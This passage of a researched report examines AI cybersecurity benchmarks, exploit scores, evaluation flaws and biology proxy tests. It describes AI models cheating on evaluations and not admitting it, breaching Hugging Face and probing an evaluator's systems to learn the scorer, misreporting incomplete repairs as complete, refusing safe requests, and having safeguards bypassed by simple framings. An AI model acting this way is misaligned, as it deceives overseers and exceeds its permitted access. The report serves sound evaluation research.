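This can make published scores confusing. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table that lists an ExploitGym score of 30.4 per cent under Claude Fable 5.1, but according to a footnote the score belongs to Mythos. The same table gives OpenAI's own model 42.4 per cent. OpenAI measured that score without production safeguards, and the version it released refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits. The table therefore compares abilities that neither public product is meant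 to offer.

Testing without safeguards is still useful because a developer needs to know what its model could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. But the results do not describe the product as released. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in real systems. It also warns that the tests left out the protections used in deployment and do not directly assess how people could misuse the released model.

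Trusted access also leaves outside researchers dependent on the companies whose models they test. A company can decide who gets access, which safeguards to remove and whether to run the test itself.

### The scores in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the highest published ExploitGym score appears to be 48.5 per cent. That score is for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI adapted for security work and released on November 5 to a small group of approved customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The table compares it with other recent scores and the two best results from May.

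| Model | ExploitGym score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI, November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | OpenAI, November |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, May |
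| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues, May |

If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 436 of them. All the models in the May study together solved only 239, even with the six-hour runs. Models became much better at writing exploits in those six months.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the test conditions changed. Wang and colleagues stopped each main run after two hours. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without its standard six-hour limit, although it says this made little difference because both models work quickly. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which tends to favour models tested at more settings.

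The same company's figures for the same model can differ. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 30.3 per cent in September, but had earlier given it 33.7 per cent in a longer type of run, according to the security company Penligent. With 898 tasks, a score near 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from chance alone. The order of Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber in the table therefore means very little, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over all three is too large to dismiss.

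Other results also point to a large jump. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same harness. Mythos Preview led ExploitBench in May with fewer than 10 points out of 16. GPT-6 Astra reached 100 per cent in September, but only 39 per cent on a set of newer flaws that it was less likely to have seen in training. ExploitGym can still distinguish between strong models, but its highest achievable score is unknown and may be well below 100 per cent.

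The 48.5 per cent may already understate what the best models can do. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure, without planting a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The safeguards were off, as in the ExploitGym tests, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use.

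## What can make an exploit score wrong

The ExploitGym scores that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 may not measure the same thing as the scores from May. Wang and colleagues counted a success only when the model had used the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer in July did not check this. If OpenAI scored its later results in the same way, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4 per cent should be compared with the 23.4 per cent of tasks on which GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret by any route, rather than with its 13.4 per cent. The improvement would still be large, but the score would have nearly doubled rather than more than tripled.

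A lenient scorer can make an exploit score overstate exploitation skill, and other factors can make it too high or too low.

### Remembered answers

Many hacking puzzles are old and have published solutions, which may be in a model's training data. A model that remembers a solution scores higher than its skill alone would allow. Evaluators can check for this by asking for the answer, called a flag, without supplying the program. In *Reveree* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4 per cent of the flags in picoCTF, a public puzzle collection, from the task descriptions alone. For 25.9 per cent it got at least four consecutive characters right. The complete flags are convincing evidence that the model remembered them. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because many flags spell out a phrase related to the puzzle and a model might guess part of it. The sample also seems to have been small.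 The percentages would fit a set of 27 puzzles, with two flags reproduced in full.

This check misses a model that has memorised the method but not the flag. On another collection, NYU CTF Bench, no model in *Reveree* reproduced a complete flag. Yet in *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found that three older models did better on that collection (14.4 per cent) than in five live contests whose solutions had not yet been published (6.3 per cent). When they told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Neither comparison isolates the effect of memory, because the live puzzles may have been harder and the instruction may also have discouraged the use of legitimate knowledge.

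A more reliable remedy is to test models on programs they cannot have seen. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) does this for *reverse engineering*, working out what a program does from its compiled form without the source code. Attackers use this skill to look for flaws in commercial software, and defenders use it to analyse malware. The benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 19 private programs that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code and include games, file compressors, network software, firmware for a fictional device and harmless imitations of malware. The researchers compiled them in different ways and added protections against analysis to some, producing 262 versions with six tasks each.

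Spence and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same kind of task on three compressors. Both models fully solved all eight versions of a small original program and all eight of a well-known public program with about 200 changed lines. On a large original program, Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly ten times the cost or more. The researchers conclude that recognising public code can take the place of analysing it. That is plausible, but the large program was also much more complicated, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from recognition.

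### Refusals

Counting refusals as failures understates what a model can do, but leaving them out can overstate it. Spence and colleagues tested eight models with the public safeguards on and scored only the runs that produced something to grade. The table shows five of the eight models, and its last column gives scores recalculated with every missing run counted as a failure.

| Model | Versions graded, of 262 | Fully solved | Share of graded versions | Share of all versions |
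|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The choice matters most for GPT-6 Astra, which often refused on safety grounds. Its score of 56.9 per cent understates its skill. The 82.3 per cent score, which excludes refusals, leaves out games and firmware entirely, because none of Astra's runs in those areas produced a gradable result. Games were one of its weakest areas in a separate test with safeguards off. It fully solved about 68 per cent of its attempts there, compared with about 94 per cent on network software, file formats and malware. Testing with safeguards off is the best check, and Astra solved 88.0 per cent overall that way, though the test also had no spending limit and used a different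 harness.

### Easier routes than the intended one

Shortcuts make a score too high. In CVE-Bench, a model must cause a particular effect on a server by exploiting a particular flaw. CAISI found several tasks in which models caused the effect without using the flaw, and GPT-4o passed one by overloading the server. On Cybench, CAISI caught GPT-5 finding the answer online three times and o3 once. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

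Newer models still try to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated the results. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

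*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles. Depending on the benchmark, the record showed a real exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of recovered flags. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent. It also changed the rankings. The correlation between the old and new order was 0.60 overall and close to zero on one benchmark.

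Some of that drop comes from legitimate solutions. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had properly worked out the answer in 115 of them and remembered it in nine. The stricter score excludes all 115, which are about 11 per cent of the 1,056 recovered flags and could account for roughly half of the drop.

These studies looked for shortcuts that models happened to take. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, asked how high a score could go with no skill. Their automated auditing system, BenchJack, examined ten popular agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, and desktop and command-line work. It found 219 distinct faults and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. After one round of repairs, the original tricks mostly stopped working,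 but a new audit found others. The share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further repairs brought that share below 10 per cent on all four, and to zero on two of them.

None of the ten audited benchmarks is an exploit benchmark. The audit measured how much cheating could inflate a score, but it didn't measure how much published scores are inflated.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

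An impossible task lowers every model's score. Before July, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If all 198 are impossible, the highest achievable score is 78 per cent, and GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5 per cent, solved about 62 per cent of the possible tasks. Some of the 198 are probably just very hard, so the real ceiling may be higher. Faults in a task's set-up can also lower every model's score. Lee and colleagues found 26 puzzles in NYU CTF Bench with problems such as missing files or incomplete materials.

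Impossible tasks also seem to encourage cheating. AISI once set up a cyber task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but the faulty task caused a security problem when it should only have lowered the score.

### Limits, harnesses and instructions

Time and cost limits usually make a score too low, especially for models that make good use of extra effort. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved the task in 5.8 per cent of SRE-Bench attempts at medium reasoning effort and 55.8 per cent at the maximum. Milner and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached $3 and counted it as a failure. This makes sense for comparing models on a fixed budget but is less informative about what a well-funded attacker could do. Running part of the benchmark with a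 much larger budget shows whether the score would keep rising past the limit.

Extra attempts can inflate a score. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the SRE-Bench versions at least once in four tries. But on 69 of the 262 versions it produced both right and wrong answers, and telling them apart required the private scorer.

A harness can favour the model it was built for and understate the skill of others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.5 per cent on SRE-Bench in a harness shared by all models and 55.8 per cent in OpenAI's own, but the second test also removed the safeguards and budget limits. To measure the effect of the harness alone, designers would have to run each model in both harnesses and change nothing else.

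One sentence of instructions can change a score. When Spence and colleagues explained more clearly how they would grade the malware tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's overall result rose from 76.3 to 82.1 per cent, while Claude Mythos 5.1 gained less than a point. Under the original wording, the scores had partly reflected how well each model guessed what the graders wanted.

### Models that think about the test

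If a model suspects it is being tested, it may hold back, which lowers its score, or focus on satisfying the scorer, which can raise it. OpenAI found the second tendency in models that had obtained correct ExploitGym answers by cheating. These models had read about the check for the intended flaw and kept trying to pass it, although OpenAI's scorer did not include that check.

OpenAI later found that running the same benchmark with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding infrastructure. Designers can check whether a model's surroundings affect its behaviour by giving it the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

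Models may go as far as attacking another company to satisfy a scorer, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym runs with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, concluded that the models could already produce the answer to any task and were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, so a passing score did not prove that a model could write the exploit.

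The incident also showed that a test of attack skill needs containment built for the strongest model that will take it. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, but its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its models had breached Hugging Face. In August, AISI reported that models had accessed GitHub, a platform for software developers, during a cyber test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. CAISI now limits internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites, which makes them somewhat less realistic.

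### Checks a designer can adopt

The first check is to prove that each task is solvable. Every SRE-Bench program has a private reference solution that earns full marks, and the researchers rerun it whenever they change the program. Designers who cannot write a working attack for every task can partly compensate by reporting results separately for tasks that a person or model has already solved. Those solutions must have used the intended flaw, because retrieving the secret another way does not show that the flaw is exploitable.

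Models also need an allowed way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A benchmark could offer the same option and include a few tasks its designers know are impossible. Comparing a model's reports on those and on solvable tasks would show whether it can tell them apart or just gives up easily.

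Auditing a sample of runs can catch both shortcuts and faults in the test, but a small random sample can miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of runs, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI reviewers to search the records and people to check what they flag. CAISI found that reviewers were more reliable when it showed them the intended solution. The audit should also include failed runs, because refusals and faulty use of tools can look like a lack of skill in a simple count of successes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found both in a review of 6,390 records.

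Designers can publish separate counts for refusals, reports that a task is impossible, runs that hit a limit, and attempts that failed for other reasons. Readers could then calculate the score with and without refusals, as in the SRE-Bench table, and see how much it changes.

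## What an exploit score says about attacks in the world

An accurate exploit score doesn't show how many real attacks will succeed. Under Kane's approach, anyone who uses the score to draw that conclusion must state the assumptions involved. Attackers must have a flaw to exploit, a reason to attack and enough money to do it. Their exploit must get past the target's defences and anyone watching, and the model's safeguards must not stop it from helping. Evidence from 2026 makes several of these assumptions more plausible than a year earlier, but the real attacks that the UK government described that autumn relied on familiar weaknesses.

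### Finding a flaw to exploit

*ExploitGym* gives the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. An attacker may have to find a flaw first, which is a different skill. Epoch AI assessed the two skills separately in a June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

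The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, so extra spending could explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

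Later tests provided stronger evidence. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software and mobile devices, according to Epoch AI. By December, two models had broken into AISI's Zero Energy network, which had no planted flaw.

A benchmark that supplies the flaw is fairly realistic for attacks that exploit known flaws. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that organisations have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers can also study a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest of these Windows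 exploits took 5.7 hours.

### A test on current versions of Firefox

Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive it, and the interval is called the *patch gap*. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, could exploit this gap. They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

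Mozilla adds Firefox security fixes to its public code before the new version ships and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For each test, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use, and build a web page that, as soon as a visitor opened it, would read a file from their computer and send it to the attacker.

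GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

The six successes are not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also needed the same previously unknown flaw, which the model found again each time. Mozilla fixed it on October 27 after a report from Ament and colleagues, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The $1,000 excludes preparation. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. An attacker might avoid some of that expense, but probably not all of it. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, which failed, though they think better instructions or a stronger model might have worked.

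Even so, the Firefox result shows that a model with a high CyberGym score could also attack a browser that millions of people were using that autumn. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Firefox result answers the common objection that such scores reflect only skill with old flaws in programs packaged for testing.

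### Defences and people watching

Software defences used to be a strong reason to discount these scores. GPT-5.5 could repeat only 21 of its 120 *ExploitGym* successes with standard defences on. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into exploits in only two of several hundred attempts (InfoQ, 2026). Those two worked only because the researchers had removed protections such as the browser's sandbox. Anthropic said Firefox's layered defences would have been effective against them.

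Seven months later, GLM-5.3 got past those defences. In one attempt, the defences blocked its first exploit, so it diagnosed the failure and added stages until the attack worked. The March and October tests had different designs, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of improvement. But a low score with defences on may not stay low for long.

There is less evidence about human defenders. An attack that takes many noisy attempts may work in a test but fail in a company where someone notices the first few. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, but left tests on simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response to future work. The possibility that human defenders would catch an attack early is probably the best remaining reason to think that exploit scores overstate the danger to well-run organisations.

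### Safeguards and the work left to do

The third assumption is that a model will help. Saebo and colleagues tested this in *CyberDualEval* with ten models and 430 tasks, each containing three requests. They classed requests for an analysis or for the two less dangerous levels of proof of concept as safe. They classed all others, including every request for an exploit, as risky.

Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, refused every risky request and between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, produced working answers to 21.6 and 41.4 per cent of the risky requests that the researchers could check. The three open-weight models almost never refused, and they produced working answers to between 59 and 64 per cent of these requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests.

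Content filters or an automatic switch to another model accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals. These protections work only while the company controls access to the model, and they can act too late. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before the refusal.

Nobody in these tests tried hard to defeat the safeguards. Saebo and colleagues did add ordinary explanations to 50 tasks, such as a claim to be testing a client's security. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on such requests fell from 54.5 per cent to as little as 20.8 per cent, depending on the explanation.

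*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. However, Ament and colleagues had a similar experience when they described their Firefox work as a security exercise and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

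When a model does help, its answer may be only part of an attack. To test whether their four-level scale captures how much work remains, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a correct proof of concept to start from.

| Level of the proof of concept | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without → with | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 3: a strong attack technique, but not a complete attack | 14 → 17 of 24 | 11 → 18 of 24 |
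| 4: an attack that works directly or after trivial changes | 15 → 26 of 27 | 21 → 26 of 27 |

Both models finished nearly every exploit when given a level 4 proof of concept, and about three-quarters when given a level 3 one. This supports using the scale to measure how much work remains. But MiMo could already write 21 of the 27 level 4 exploits on its own, so the proof of concept added only five. As models improve, withholding a dangerous file makes less difference to anyone who can use a good model.

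The scale also depends on expert judgement. Pairs of experts gave the same level in only 52.5 per cent of cases, though they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky in 82.4 per cent.

### Access, money and motive

Attackers who cannot use the best closed models can wait for open models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay for cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. AISI found a four-month gap between GLM-5.2 and comparable closed models on 70 short tasks.

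Open models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved reliably, according to The Decoder. At these prices, money limits only the most ambitious attacks. A criminal group could afford even the $1,000 for a Firefox exploit, but it would still have to attract visitors to the page containing the exploit, avoid detection and profit from what it stole.

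No exploit benchmark measures motive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If so, more capable models will mainly help people who already wanted to attack, including some who lacked the skill or the time.

### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

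An exploit score describes only the attacker's side. If the same models helped defenders more than attackers, successful attacks could fall even as scores rose. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides on flaws with no published solution. They chose five pieces of software in their areas of expertise. Four had flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that the makers had not yet patched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had constructed.

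Seven combinations of model and harness tried to write an exploit for a flaw and, in separate runs, to repair the same flaw. Each task had a three-hour limit. Programs scored the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

| Model | Exploit score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
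| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI model through Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Exploit scores were higher than repair scores on three of the five pieces of software, and on two of those three no repair earned any credit. Repair scores were higher on the other two pieces. Exploit scores averaged 0.16 higher overall, but partial credit means something different for an exploit and a repair, so this difference doesn't measure the size of attackers' advantage. Safeguards may have lowered some exploit scores, but they don't obviously explain OpenAI's, because a model that the researchers reached through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security work, did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

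Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.5 reproduced the effects of 201 and repaired 178, and Opus 4.7 reproduced 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired slightly more than it reproduced, 175 against 161, but that difference could be due to chance. These results can't show how much publication inflates a score, because the models, tasks and scoring differed from those in the main test.

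In a smaller experiment, the researchers told GPT-6 Sol where in the code to look. The hint raised the score in one of seven matched pairs of exploit attempts, lowered it in two and made no difference in four. Seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that finding the flaw was the main obstacle.

The researchers then let an attacking agent read each of a defending agent's repairs before trying again. Both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is less bad for defenders than it sounds, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the software, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish whether the repair had worked at first.

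A more informative count is that in 92 of 524 test periods (about 18 per cent), another exploit worked after the defender had stopped the original one. Although some of the repairs were unfinished at that point, this is a reason to be cautious about patching scores such as BountyBench's, which require a repair to stop one known exploit. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Of 12 repairs to unpublished flaws that agents described as complete, nine did not earn full marks.

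The answer to the title's question depends on the model and the software. The study pits agents against each other, so its results could differ for a security team that checks an AI's repairs before installing them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent tools designed for authorised security testing, and running them on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold in a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

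The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offered. The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

This account suggests that exploit benchmarks miss much of what makes AI useful to attackers. An agent that keeps trying forgotten passwords and old, unpatched flaws at thousands of organisations can do a lot of damage without the skill that *ExploitGym* measures. Attacks could therefore rise even if exploit scores stayed the same.

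The reports are incomplete, however, because the agency mostly learns about attacks that someone has noticed, and a quiet attack with a new exploit is less likely to be noticed. Exploits also seem to be arriving sooner. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that in July a researcher at the security company Dream described an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and then aimed it at government customers. The speed alone doesn't prove that the attacker used AI.

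A week after its report on familiar weaknesses, the National Cyber Security Centre called the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the report described what attackers had been doing, while the later comment was about what the strongest models could do in a test with their safeguards off.

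Defenders disagree about the longer term. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more at first, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find will erode attackers' long-term advantage, because defenders will be able to find the same ones. The software developer Willison notes that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox per month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. But Ament and colleagues showed that a published fix can help attackers until it reaches users. KIberblick reports that the team worries most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

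### Why a score can be both too high and too low

Benchmarks overstate risk when they remove obstacles that attackers face, as *ExploitGym* does in its main results. *ExploitGym* also covers only the exploit, while a real campaign includes finding targets, delivering the attack and avoiding detection.

Exploit scores understate risk when the benchmark limits what an attacker could do. The main *ExploitGym* runs allowed two hours and one attempt on an assigned flaw, while GLM-5.3 had 48 hours and could choose among Firefox's unpublished and newly fixed flaws. Impossible tasks also lower the score. *ExploitGym*'s designers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow the required attack with defences off. On that estimate, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5 per cent is 69 to 81 per cent of the highest possible score.

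The two errors don't cancel out, because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose an automated attack fails against 199 organisations in every 200. An attacker who tries it on 10,000 organisations still breaks into about 50, even though a test against one typical network would probably record a failure.

How far to discount a score therefore depends on the decision. A developer about to publish a model's weights should discount the score very little for safeguards, since other people will be able to remove them, and should assume that some users will spend far more time and money than the test allowed. If the model is closed, the developer can discount the same score more, as long as the filters work. An organisation deciding how quickly to install updates learns more from the Firefox test than from any *ExploitGym* percentage, because the Firefox test measured how soon an attack could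 follow a published fix.

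## How biological and chemical benchmarks use safer substitute tasks

*ExploitGym* could limit the harm from its exploits by using flaws that already had patches. In biology and chemistry, no update can stop a published method for making a dangerous agent from working. Vaccines, treatments and controls on materials may help, but they usually take much longer to arrive than a patch and may not cover that agent.

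Checking answers is also harder. A program can safely test an exploit by running it on an isolated machine, but nobody can safely test instructions for a weapon by following them. Designers therefore mostly use proxy tasks, which test a related skill that they expect to correlate with the dangerous one.

### The price of a safer question

A designer can make a benchmark task safer to release by replacing a dangerous organism with a harmless relative, asking about a single step of a long process, or testing factual knowledge instead of asking for a plan. But each change adds an assumption to any estimate of risk based on the score.

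These assumptions can fail even when each of them looks reasonable. Suppose that scores on a written test correlate 0.7 with skill at planning experiments, and that planning skill correlates 0.7 with success in the laboratory. It is tempting to conclude that the written test predicts laboratory success fairly well. But if *a* and *b* are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere within

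*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

which here means anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Two strong links are compatible with no relation at all between the test and laboratory success, so researchers have to measure that relation directly.

Three well-known benchmarks make this trade in different ways.

| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025, revised 2026 | 2026 |
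| What the model does | Chooses one of four answers | Picks every true statement from a list | Completes a task with software tools |
| What it covers | Knowledge close to hazardous knowledge | Solving practical problems in virology experiments | Separate steps of a longer process |
| Who can see the questions | Everyone | The questions are private | Everyone for two tasks, but the third prompt is private |

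### WMDP and the questions it left out

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge because AI companies were mostly testing for it in private. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They then wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is a component of it. The original set had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000. *ICCU* (2026), which uses WMDP to test a method of suppressing knowledge in models, describes a version with 3,668 questions.

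Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

The researchers kept 122 of the rejected biology questions to test the proxy. They gave the private and public questions to two models, before and after trying to remove the models' hazardous knowledge. In all four comparisons, accuracy was similar on the two sets. This supports the proxy, but four comparisons are limited evidence. Both sets also came from the same project and used the same scoring procedure, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard, the shared method may explain some of the agreement.

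According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. WMDP is therefore better for ruling out danger than for proving it. This was more useful in 2024 than it is now, because few current models score low enough to rule anything out. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 58.6 to 78.2 per cent for 13 open-weight models on the chemistry questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

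Reflection AI interprets the 62.4 per cent score of its own model, Beam, as a sign of limited knowledge. This may be too reassuring, because the scorer used whichever answer letter Beam gave the highest probability, so Beam could not reason first. By contrast, Reflection AI let every model reason at its highest setting in the biology tests.

WMDP is also used as a target for *unlearning*, which means changing a model to remove certain knowledge. Li and colleagues' method lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to what guessing would achieve. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, and the method does not stop people from teaching an open model the hazardous material again. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning on chemistry because they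 were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

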